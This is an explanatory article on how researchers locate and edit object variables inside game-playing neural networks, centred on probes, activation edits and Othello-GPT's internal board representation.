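# Finding and Editing Object Variables in the World Models of Game-Playing AI

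## Object variables in game-playing networks and how they are tested

An object variable is a quantity inside a neural network that represents a property of one thing in the network's world, such as the ball's column in Pong or a square's owner in Othello. Networks that play games or learn to predict how they go often develop these variables without anyone designing them. Looking for them is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

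A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing one input. For example, a network might play Pong, an early video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. It receives the last few frames of the screen as a long list of pixel values. Each layer turns the list it gets into another list, and the last layer outputs a score for each joystick move. The numbers between the input and the output are activations. They change with the input, whereas the network's weights are fixed after training. Usually, one vector or grid of activations summarises the current situation, and this is called the *latent state*. The ball's column may be spread across hundreds of numbers in the latent state, rather than stored in one, and those numbers may also encode the paddles and the score.

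A *world model* is the part of a network that represents the state of the game or predicts how it changes. It is explicit if the designers built it as a separate predictor. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reduces the many designs to a common core, in which an encoder turns an observation into a latent state and a transition function turns a latent state and (usually) an action into the next latent state. Optional parts use the latent state to compute other outputs, such as the next picture, the expected reward or the move to make. Running the transition function repeatedly on its own output, without new observations, produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted future states.

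An implicit world model arises when a network is trained for some other task. For example, a chess network can be trained only to continue the written records of games, without ever being shown a board. Late in a game, it is hard to produce a legal move without tracking where the pieces are, so training favours a network that tracks them. With an explicit world model, the designers know which part of the system contains the model, but they still do not know where its latent state represents a particular object, such as a ball.

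An object variable is controllable if a researcher can set it to a chosen value inside the network with a predictable effect. This is different from what the player controls in the game. In Pong, for example, the player moves only the paddle, but a researcher may be able to control the network's variable for the ball and not the one for the paddle.

### Why games, and why anyone wants to know

Games are convenient for studying object variables because the variables' true values can always be found exactly, unlike a property such as the tone of a letter. An Atari console stores the ball's coordinates in memory, and a short program can work out a chess or Othello board from the list of moves. Researchers can therefore label any number of activations with the correct values. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) defines a board state property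 as any function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1. For example, a function might return 1 if a particular square holds a black disc. Othello has 128 functions of this kind, one for each of the two colours on each of the 64 squares.

The rules also determine what would have happened in a different position. In Othello, players capture discs by trapping them between two of their own, and the captured discs change colour. If someone flips one disc by hand, the rules still determine which moves are legal on the altered board, even if no real game could have reached it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this to test Othello-GPT, a network that predicts Othello moves. They changed its activations to correspond to a board that differed in one square, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

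Object variables matter beyond games because a goal that refers to an object has to be linked to whatever represents that object inside the AI. *ontology identification*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, considers an AI that should make as much diamond as possible. Diamond has a precise definition, carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms, but the programmer still has to find out which numbers in the AI's model represent carbon. Showing the AI graphite and diamonds on a webcam and observing what activates might work, but the programmer would have to start over if the AI later revised its internal representation to save computation.

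*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* is more hopeful. It proposes finding the AI's internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, finding the internal process it uses to search for good actions, and pointing that process at that concept. Safety checks also require finding concepts inside the AI. An alarm that should sound when a robot plans to drive through a person must get the person's position from the robot's own model or rely on a separate model that may disagree with it. Moving the ball in a network's model of Pong is much simpler than either task, but if researchers cannot find and move the ball, there is little reason to expect them to succeed with a concept such as carbon.

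### Tools for reading and changing activations

The basic tool for reading object variables is the *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained to recover a property of the game from the network's activations. Researchers run the network on many games, save the activations together with the true value of the property, fit the probe on some of the games and score it on the others. A linear probe computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, $w$ contains one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. Probes with a hidden layer can also detect nonlinear encodings, but they can compute the property themselves from information that the network never combined. A high score from a powerful probe is therefore weaker evidence that the network represents the property, so careful studies add control tests.

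An *edit* is a deliberate change to activations that should set one variable to a chosen value. A linear probe supplies an obvious candidate, which is to push the activations along the probe's own weights. If the reading is $s$ and the researcher wants $s^*$, the smallest change that achieves it is

$$h^* = h + \frac{s^* - s}{w \cdot w}\, w .$$

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) uses the general form of this formula, which sets many variables at once. A probe with a hidden layer has no such formula, so the researcher shifts the activations in many small steps, each in a direction that brings the probe's output closer to the desired value.

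Editing one variable can also change another, as an example with a two-number latent state shows. Let the latent state be $h = (2, 1)$, and let the probe for the ball's column have weights $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no constant. The probe's reading is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. To make it 5, the formula adds $3w = (1.8, 2.4)$ (the division changes nothing here because $w \cdot w = 1$), and the latent state becomes $(3.8, 3.4)$. The reading is now $2.28 + 2.72 = 5$, as intended. But suppose the ball's row also has a probe, with weights $u = (1, 0)$, so that the row is the first number in the latent state. The edit should have moved the ball only sideways, but it also changed the row from 2 to 3.8. It is therefore not a *selective edit*, which changes the intended variable and leaves the others as they were.

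The size of the side effect is 3 times the overlap $w \cdot u = 0.6$, and it vanishes only if the two sets of weights are perpendicular. A researcher who knows $u$ can avoid the side effect by adding $(0, 3.75)$ instead, which is a somewhat larger push. This gives $(2, 4.75)$, where the column reads 5 and the row still reads 2. However, this protects only the variables the researcher thought to protect, and if a third variable also had to stay fixed, two numbers would generally be too few to allow any edit.

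Some side effects are correct. For example, the distance between the ball and paddle should change when the ball moves. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore require stability only in the variables that the change should not affect.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call the two requirements for an edit completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how thoroughly the edit changes the representation of the intended property, and selectivity is how little it disturbs the rest. The edit to $(3.8, 3.4)$ is complete but unselective, while making no edit is perfectly selective but not at all complete. They measured both with separate probes trained on different data, because the probe used to make an edit can't reliably evaluate it (in the two-number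 case, it reads 5 by construction). Every method they tried on the language model BERT traded completeness against selectivity. They tested English grammar, not games, but the two-number arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject.

In *activation patching*, which needs no probe, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other and watches the output. Suppose a Pong network gives the move "up" a probability of 0.9 when the ball is heading for the top of the screen and 0.1 when it is heading for the bottom. Copying one layer's activations from the first case into the second raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) expresses such a result as the share of the gap that the patch recovers, here $(0.7 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.75$. A score near 1 means that the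 copied activations are enough to carry whatever distinguishes the two inputs. The researcher has to choose the inputs carefully to know whether that is the ball's height, its speed or something else.

Probes also presuppose that the researcher knows what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a long list $c$ of feature strengths, its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them, and training minimises

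$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises total feature strength, which drives most of the list to zero. The dictionary is much longer than $x$ because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap as $w$ and $u$ do. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for. For a board game, a program can do this by comparing when each feature is active with the 128 true-or-false facts about the board.

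Some game-playing programs plan with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures. The program follows the moves that look best so far until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, estimates how good that position is, and uses the estimate to update its evaluation of every move that led there. After many repetitions, it has explored the promising moves most, and it typically plays the one it tried most often. In MuZero, a system from Google DeepMind, the positions in the tree are latent states that the network predicts, so the contents of those states directly affect which move the program chooses.

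### What counts as a world model

Researchers have used "world model" so loosely that people can argue about it without disagreeing on any fact. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can check. Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner. An observation function $\alpha$ (the camera) produces the input $X$ from the world $W$ (the living room), and a network turns $X$ into an output $Y$ (commands to the motors). They split the network at some layer into $f_1$, which takes $X$ to the latent state $Z$, and $f_2$, which takes $Z$ to $Y$. They also include a much simpler space $M$, the robot's position on a floor plan.

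The diagram has two routes from the world to the floor plan. On the direct route, a function $\varphi$ takes the real room and returns the robot's position on the plan. The other route passes through the camera $\alpha$ and the first half of the network $f_1$, and then a function $g$ extracts a position from the latent state. The latent state contains the world model $M$ if both routes give the same result, $\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$. For Pong, $W$ is the state of the console, $\alpha$ draws the screen, $M$ is the ball's column, and $g$ is a probe. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must come from classes of simple functions fixed beforehand, such as weighted sums for $g$. Otherwise the definition would exclude almost nothing, since a complicated enough $g$ could build a floor plan out of almost anything.

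This still lets in trivial cases, which three further conditions rule out. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function computes $M$ directly from the input $X$. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) found that in the Atari game Breakout, a linear probe on the raw pixels recovers the paddle's position almost perfectly but fails completely on the ball's. Finding the paddle's position in a network's latent state is therefore no evidence that the network learned anything. The same problem can arise when the input is a history of observations. By a theorem of Floris Takens, a long enough series of single measurements of a system generally contains a smoothly deformed copy of the system's whole state, even before a network processes it.

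A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function computes $M$ from the output $Y$. A network that outputs the ball's coordinates will contain them, so finding them inside it is not evidence of an emergent world model.

The remaining condition is that the model be *causal*. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that some aspect of the output follow from $M$ alone, because the latent state might hold a perfect copy of the ball's column that the second half of the network never uses. If the whole output follows from $M$, the model is causally complete, which they expect only in small artificial tasks. Their example of a partly causal model is a single neuron in a network that had learned to write Amazon reviews. Holding the neuron at 0 made the reviews negative and holding it at 1 made them positive, though the neuron did not determine the next letter. They add that it makes sense to test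 the causal condition on latent states that no real input produces. Edits are likely to create such states, since an edited value such as $(3.8, 3.4)$ may not correspond to any position in the game.

In practice these equalities hold only approximately, so a network may contain a world model by this definition and also rely on rules of thumb that bypass it. The definition deliberately excludes actions and their consequences, and therefore planning.

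### Located, editable, used in planning

Three questions apply to any object variable in a game-playing network. The first is whether it is *located*, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations on unseen games better than the same kind of probe can from the raw input or from an untrained network. The comparison with the raw input tests the "learned" condition. The comparison with an untrained network is needed because even random weights preserve much of the input. Brodjian and colleagues trained a network on a version of Othello without flipping, in which a disc's square already determines its colour. Their probes recovered the board perfectly from both the trained network and one with random weights.

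*Searching for Goals* reports a less artificial failure, an attempt to find and change the current goal of an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The agent has about 5 million parameters. Linear probes on its activations predicted the candidate goals accurately, but probes on the raw observation did about as well, since the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the sensible next step obvious. Pushing the activations along the probes' weights did not make the agent pursue a different goal.

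A variable is *editable* if setting it changes the network's output as the altered game would require, without changing anything else. After an edit to the ball's position, for example, the ball should appear in the new position and the paddles should stay where they were. A large change in the output is not enough, because noise can produce one. A linear probe can also read a variable accurately even though editing along the probe's direction fails to control it. In another experiment, Brodjian and colleagues had networks predict a simple one-dimensional view of two moving discs. They edited the latent state until the linear probe gave exactly the new position they wanted for one disc, but the predicted view barely changed.

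A variable is *used in planning* if editing it changes the predicted futures or plans from which the agent chooses its action. A change of action alone doesn't show this. After an edit to the ball's row, a Pong agent might move its paddle up simply because its later layers turn "ball above the paddle" into "go up", without looking ahead. To show planning, an experiment must find that the edit altered a rollout, a search tree or a plan in the activations, and that the action changed to match.

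Liu and Chen tested whether an edit alters the predicted future, using a model of two colliding objects with a latent state of 192 numbers. They edited the latent state once, then ran the model for 12 steps without new observations or further correction. Edits to an object's velocity produced the intended future, but edits to its position failed the checks for specificity. That world had no player and so no action to choose. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tests the effect on actions, in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and has no explicit world model. It probed for concepts that a plan would need, followed how plans formed in the activations, and then intervened on those plans to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones and has no evident reason to plan,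 so the open questions there are whether the squares of the board can be located and edited.

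## Othello-GPT: reading and editing the squares of the board

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the centre squares, and black moves first. Players take turns putting a disc of their own colour on an empty square, and each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's. Discs are trapped when they form an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

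In this example, letters mark the rows and numbers mark the columns. Black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4. If black opens with D6, the white disc on D5 lies between D6 and D4, so it turns black. Black now holds D4, D5, D6 and E5, while white holds only E4. White must trap a black disc between its new disc and E4, which leaves three legal moves: C4 (trapping D4), C6 (trapping D5) and E6 (trapping E5).

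The list of moves so far contains only D6 and doesn't record that D5 changed colour. Later in a game, a disc may have changed colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. Anyone who has only the list must work out these changes to know which moves are legal.

### The network and its training

Othello-GPT has to predict legal moves from such a list. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. The network is a transformer, like the language models behind chatbots, but its vocabulary consists of 60 move names, one for each square outside the centre. Nothing in the input indicates that there is a board, that C4 is next to B4 or that the discs have two colours.

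For each move in the list, the network keeps a vector of 512 activations. Each of its eight layers adds to this vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier moves (called attention) and partly by processing the vector on its own. After the last layer, the network scores each of the 60 squares as a possible next move by taking a weighted sum of the 512 activations. The network has 25.3 million parameters (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*).

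On games it had not seen in training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this result. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues trained a new network without any games that began with one of them, C5, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

### The first probes

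Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the 512 activations. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, only modestly better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. For probes with one hidden layer, the error rate fell from 11.3% after Othello-GPT's first layer to 1.7% after its seventh.

A probe with a hidden layer might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the activations, so the comparison with an untrained network matters more here. On that network, the nonlinear probes still misclassified more than 25% of squares, hardly better than the linear ones. The hidden layer was not enough to reconstruct the board from a scrambled copy of the moves, so training must have made the board much easier to read from the activations. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the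 board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

### Flipping one disc

To find out whether the network's predictions depend on this representation, Li and colleagues changed it. In the example opening, suppose a researcher turns D5 back to white after black has played D6, and changes nothing else. White would then hold D5 and E4, and black would hold D4, D6 and E5. It is still white's turn. C4 and E6 remain legal. C6 becomes illegal, because the disc it would have trapped is now white. Three moves become legal because they trap a black disc against D5: D3 (trapping D4), D7 (trapping D6) and F5 (trapping E5).

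| | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Real board, D5 black | C4, C6, E6 |
| Edited board, D5 white | C4, D3, D7, E6, F5 |

If the edit had no effect, the network would still predict the three moves in the first row. It would make four errors by including C6 and leaving out D3, D7 and F5. Opening with D6 always turns D5 black, so no game can reach the edited board, and the network can't have learned the second row from an example.

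The edit works on the vector for the latest move. Li and colleagues run the network as far as a chosen layer, apply the probe to the vector $x$ there, and calculate a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that measures how far the probe's output $p(x)$ is from the desired board $B'$. When they trained the probe, they reduced this loss by adjusting the probe's weights. Now they keep the probe fixed and adjust the activations instead:

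$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Li and colleagues repeat the step until the probe's output matches the new board, then let the network compute its next layer from the edited vector. That layer also uses the vectors of earlier moves, which still reflect the real game, so it can undo the edit. In one example they show, the flipped disc returned to its old colour in the next layer. They therefore repeat the edit after every remaining layer, and in that example the disc eventually stayed flipped.

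They tested the method on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. If the edited board had, say, five legal moves, they took the network's five highest-scoring moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones.

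These results came from editing the last five of the eight layers. Starting earlier meant changing layers where the network's representation of the board was not yet reliable, while starting later left too few layers to compute the effects of the edit.

The score also gives some evidence that the edits are selective. The legal moves depend on many squares at once, so accidentally flipping another square would often produce an error, though a flip that left the legal moves unchanged would go unnoticed. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the probe's reading of the other 63 squares, but this didn't clearly help. One version of the edit averaged 0.22 errors without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight.

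Editing can also show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues took a predicted move, edited each square in turn and recorded how much the move's probability fell. The squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal, namely the trapped discs and the disc at the far end of the line. The method misses some of these squares when a move traps discs along two lines, because the move is still legal along one line after an edit breaks the other.

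### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The apparent nonlinearity depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network but labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

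The new labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. White's legal moves on any board are the moves black would have if every disc changed colour. A network can therefore use the same procedure to predict both players' moves if it represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is. In the example opening, the black disc on D4 is "yours" after black plays D6, since white is about to move. If D4 is still black after white's reply, it becomes "mine", since black is about to move.

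This alternation defeats a linear probe for black and white. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal, and white when they differ. Suppose a linear probe computes $am + bt + c$ and gives a positive number for every black disc and a negative number for every white one. The two cases in which the disc is black require

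$$a + b + c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + c > 0,$$

and adding these gives $c > 0$. The two cases in which it is white require

$$a - b + c < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a + b + c < 0,$$

and adding these gives $c < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions, even if the activations contain $m$ and $t$ perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two, and this is probably how the first nonlinear probes succeeded.

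In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same contrast in an eight-layer network they trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe classified correctly after five of the eight layers, with Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes for comparison.

| Labels and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
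|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear (Hazineh and colleagues) | 75.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Mine/yours/empty, linear (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

With the right labels, the simpler probe is more accurate at every layer. Later work has confirmed this many times. Cao and colleagues classified 99.4% of squares correctly with linear probes after a middle layer, and *MetaOthello* (2026) found that such probes also work on networks trained on Othello variants with altered rules.

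### How much of the score comes from tracking flips

A linear probe for black and white still gets about 75% of squares right, but that figure is hard to judge because many squares are empty and a disc often still has the colour of the player who placed it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured the accuracy achievable from such facts alone. Garg compares each probe with a floor, the accuracy available from a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, the accuracy available from the whole input. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

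To set a floor for probe performance, Garg trained a classifier on facts that involve no flipping, such as whether anyone has played on a square, which player did and how many moves ago. These facts describe the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Any performance above this floor must come from information about flips.

For black, white and empty, the floor was 0.762 and the linear probe on the network's activations scored 0.745. The probe therefore did slightly worse than a classifier that ignores flips and never touches the network. For mine, yours and empty, the floor was 0.803 and the probe scored 0.986. The share of the available improvement that it achieved was

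$$\frac{0.986 - 0.803}{1 - 0.803} = 0.93 .$$

Garg also gave a linear probe both the simple facts and the activations. Adding the activations barely changed the probe's accuracy with black and white labels (−0.001) but raised it by 0.180 with mine and yours labels.

The share depends on the floor. When Garg allowed nonlinear classifiers to use the same facts, the floors rose to 0.80 and 0.81, and the mine/yours probe's share was 0.92. A classifier that guessed at likely flips would raise the floor further. The comparison is also consistent with Li and colleagues' broader claim, since a nonlinear probe for black and white reached 0.89 in Garg's experiments, well above its floor of 0.80. Garg trained that probe on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues used, so 0.89 probably understates what a nonlinear probe can recover.

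The owner of a square in Othello-GPT comfortably meets the standard set for a located variable. Probes recover it on unseen games but fail on an untrained network, and they are far more accurate than predictions made from the moves without tracking flips.

### Editing with a single vector

Once the board is linearly readable, the edit becomes much simpler as well. The probe has one vector of weights for every combination of square and label. To turn a disc on square $s$ into one of "mine", Nanda and colleagues add that square's "mine" vector to the activations:

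$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{s,\text{mine}} .$$

This edit adds a vector once, at a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher must choose, instead of minimising a loss through a series of small steps. In the example opening, white is about to move and D5 should become white, so the researcher adds the "mine" vector for D5. One move later, black is about to move, so turning a disc white would need the "yours" vector.

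On 1,000 test cases, this edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, close to the 0.12 achieved by Li and colleagues' method. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the "empty" vector for an occupied square. This reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports nearly perfect edits with linear probes. These results make it hard to argue that the earlier edits worked only because an optimiser had found unusual activations that happened to produce the right moves.

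The network also has a linear variable for whether a disc has just changed colour. Nanda and colleagues picked one of the discs that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" vector, instead of adding a vector for "mine" or "yours". Measured against the board with that disc unflipped, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The edit has a real effect, but it is much less precise than editing the disc's owner directly.

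All these edits act on several layers. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions change only if they edit enough layers, and they suggest two reasons. Each layer adds to the vector without erasing what earlier layers added, so information about the original disc may remain available in another form. Alternatively, later layers may compensate for a disturbance, as other researchers have found in language models.

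### Where an edit to one layer works

Hazineh and colleagues tested how much an edit to a single layer can achieve. They took a position with two possible next moves, such as white's C4 and C6 in the example. They ran the network on the game with C6, and at one layer they replaced its activations with ones that the probe would read as the board after C4. If the edit worked, the network's scores for the following move should resemble those it gives when C4 is really played. They averaged the resemblance over 50 games for each layer and each stage of the game.

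The edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no apparent effect on the prediction in the last two layers, even though the probe was most accurate there, at 99.5%. Probe accuracy alone would therefore have been a poor guide to where to edit.

Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the board is complete by the middle layers and that the network uses it there, which is plausible given the network's structure. A move is legal only if, along at least one of up to eight lines, an opponent's disc is next to the chosen square and one of the player's own discs is at the far end. A weighted sum can't compute this combination of conditions, and only a weighted sum remains after the last layer, so correcting the board there is too late for the network to work out new legal moves from it.

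The same reasoning helps explain their results on smaller networks. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, still predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from a one-layer network about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, but editing the board did not change the one-layer network's predictions as it should have. Its board can be located but not edited, and the network must find most of its legal moves some other way. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one.

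The evidence is mixed on whether the network still uses its representation of the board late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that it then relies more on surface statistics, because few moves remain possible. But when Nanda and colleagues edited several layers in positions after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The two groups measured success differently, but the simplest explanation for their different results is that an edit to one layer is too weak to override the rest of the network at that stage. Other experiments on how the network computes its moves suggest that it may use both the board and surface statistics.

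### Squares and colours as separate factors

The linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated facts, one for each of the 64 squares with each of the three labels. It has separate weight vectors for "D5 is mine" and "D5 is yours", and nothing in the probe links them to D5 or to the idea of "mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for such links in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each label (they call the labels colours), and combines them.

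The probe first uses a linear map to turn the 512 activations into a small matrix $B$. It then calculates the score for square $s$ having colour $c$ as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c ,$$

and picks the colour with the highest score. The formula is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the square's vector if the colour's stays fixed, and the other way round. The underlying idea is that $B$ is a sum over the squares, in which each square contributes the product of its own vector and the vector of its current colour:

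$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top} ,$$

where $y(s)$ is the colour on square $s$.

To see why the formula recovers the right colour, suppose the square vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Multiplying $B$ by $r_s$ then removes the contributions of every other square and leaves $f_{y(s)}$, so the score is $f_{y(s)} \cdot f_c$. As a made-up example, let the colour vectors be $(1, 1)$ for mine, $(1, -1)$ for yours and $(-1, 0)$ for empty. If D5 is yours, its scores are 0 for mine, 2 for yours and −1 for empty, so the probe correctly picks yours. The first number in each colour vector distinguishes occupied squares from empty ones, and the second distinguishes the two players. Lee and colleagues found the same two distinctions in the colour vectors their probe learned.

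In Lee and colleagues' main example, the square vectors have 52 numbers and the colour vectors have 2. Sixty-four vectors can't all be perpendicular in 52 dimensions, so the square vectors overlap slightly, but the probe still classifies 99% of squares correctly. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. The linear probe's 192 vectors might just be partly redundant, so Lee and colleagues also compressed that probe to about the same size by a standard method that assumes nothing about squares or colours. Its accuracy fell to 85%, so splitting the board into squares and colours evidently captures something that generic compression misses.

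An edit with this probe replaces one product in the sum. To change square $s$ from its old colour to a new one, the required change is

$$\Delta B = r_s (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^{\top} .$$

With the invented vectors, turning D5 from yours to mine gives $f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}} = (0, 2)$. The edit changes only the part that records the owner and keeps the part that marks D5 as occupied. Lee and colleagues then use the pseudo-inverse of the probe's linear map to convert $\Delta B$ into a change in the 512 activations. This gives the smallest change that comes as close as possible to producing $\Delta B$ in the probe's output, which they rescale to a chosen strength.

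Lee and colleagues edit several squares at once by adding the changes for the individual squares and converting the total. The vectors from an ordinary linear probe can be added in the same way. In 1,000 test positions, both kinds of edit brought the errors close to zero, including when they changed several squares together. This is stronger evidence of control than flipping one disc, because a combined edit would fail if changing one square seriously disturbed another. However, Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths separately for each test position. Their result shows that an effective strength usually exists, but a researcher who didn't already know the right legal moves might have trouble choosing it.

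The new probe offers no clear advantage for control, since linear edits do equally well, but it does describe how the variables for different squares are related. Its square vectors reflect the layout of the board, which the network never received. For each square, Lee and colleagues looked up the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of them were true neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When they replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the figure was 24%, so the probe and the statistics of the game explain only part of the pattern.

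Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself multiplies square vectors by colour vectors, or that it stores the two in separate places. If the square vectors have 64 numbers instead of 52, the probe can copy each of the linear probe's 192 vectors separately, so its success doesn't show that those vectors share any structure.

### No test of planning

Othello-GPT learns to predict moves in games where each move is chosen at random from the legal ones. The best possible prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability, regardless of whether it helps win the game. Which moves are legal depends only on the current board and whose turn it is, so looking ahead could not improve the predictions. This means the edits to the board don't test whether the model plans.

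Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, where some foresight might help predict an expert's next move. In that network, editing squares that don't affect whether a move is legal often changed the move's probability. Strategic knowledge could explain this, but so could a simple preference for certain disc formations. Li and colleagues did not look for a plan inside the network.

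## Othello-GPT: how the board is computed and where it fails

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses its board, but they don't explain how it works out the board from a list of moves. A conventional program would replay the game, placing one disc at a time and flipping whatever that disc traps. Othello-GPT can't do that because it has only eight layers and games can last 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the model probably combines many independent rules instead, each of which covers a small part of the board and is often only approximately right.

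### One neuron's rule

Each layer contains 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 512 activations and, if the sum is high enough, adds its own vector to them. Lin and colleagues found that one neuron in the second layer is active if the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A4 is on the top edge of the board, and the other three squares lie directly below it.

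Suppose black has just played A4. White moves next, so black's discs are "yours" and white's are "mine".

| Before the move | Correct labels after it | Effect of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| B4 white, C4 white, D4 black | B4, C4 and D4 all yours | Right about all three |
| B4 black, C4 white, D4 black | B4 yours, C4 mine, D4 yours | Wrong about C4 |

In the first case, black traps B4 and C4 against D4, and the whole column becomes black. In the second, the disc on B4 is already black, so the move traps nothing in this column and must be legal because it traps discs along another line. The neuron is active anyway, since it responds only to whether the squares are occupied. Lin and colleagues found that the network takes longer to compute the correct owners in such cases, but later layers usually fix the mistake.

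Occupancy is much easier to compute than ownership, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves. The network checks B4 using a first-layer neuron that blocks the rule by default and three attention heads that switch this neuron off if B4 appears among the earlier moves. D4 needs no check because centre squares are never empty.

Other neurons use the board state to compute which moves are legal. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, one for each combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. For example, a move in a corner can trap one to six discs in each of three directions, which gives 18 patterns. In the fifth to seventh layers, they found neurons that are active almost exactly when the board contains one of a few patterns for a particular move. These neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns.

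### How many neurons follow rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for rule-based neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether D5 is "yours" or whether the latest move flipped it. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%).

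The other neurons may still follow rules that such small trees can't express. For example, a rule for trapping four discs needs six conditions, one each for the empty square, the four discs and the disc at the far end. But a tree that explains 70% of a neuron's variation still leaves 30% unexplained.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the trees capture what the well-explained neurons contribute by replacing those neurons with the trees' outputs. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply, especially when the neurons were in the sixth and seventh layers.

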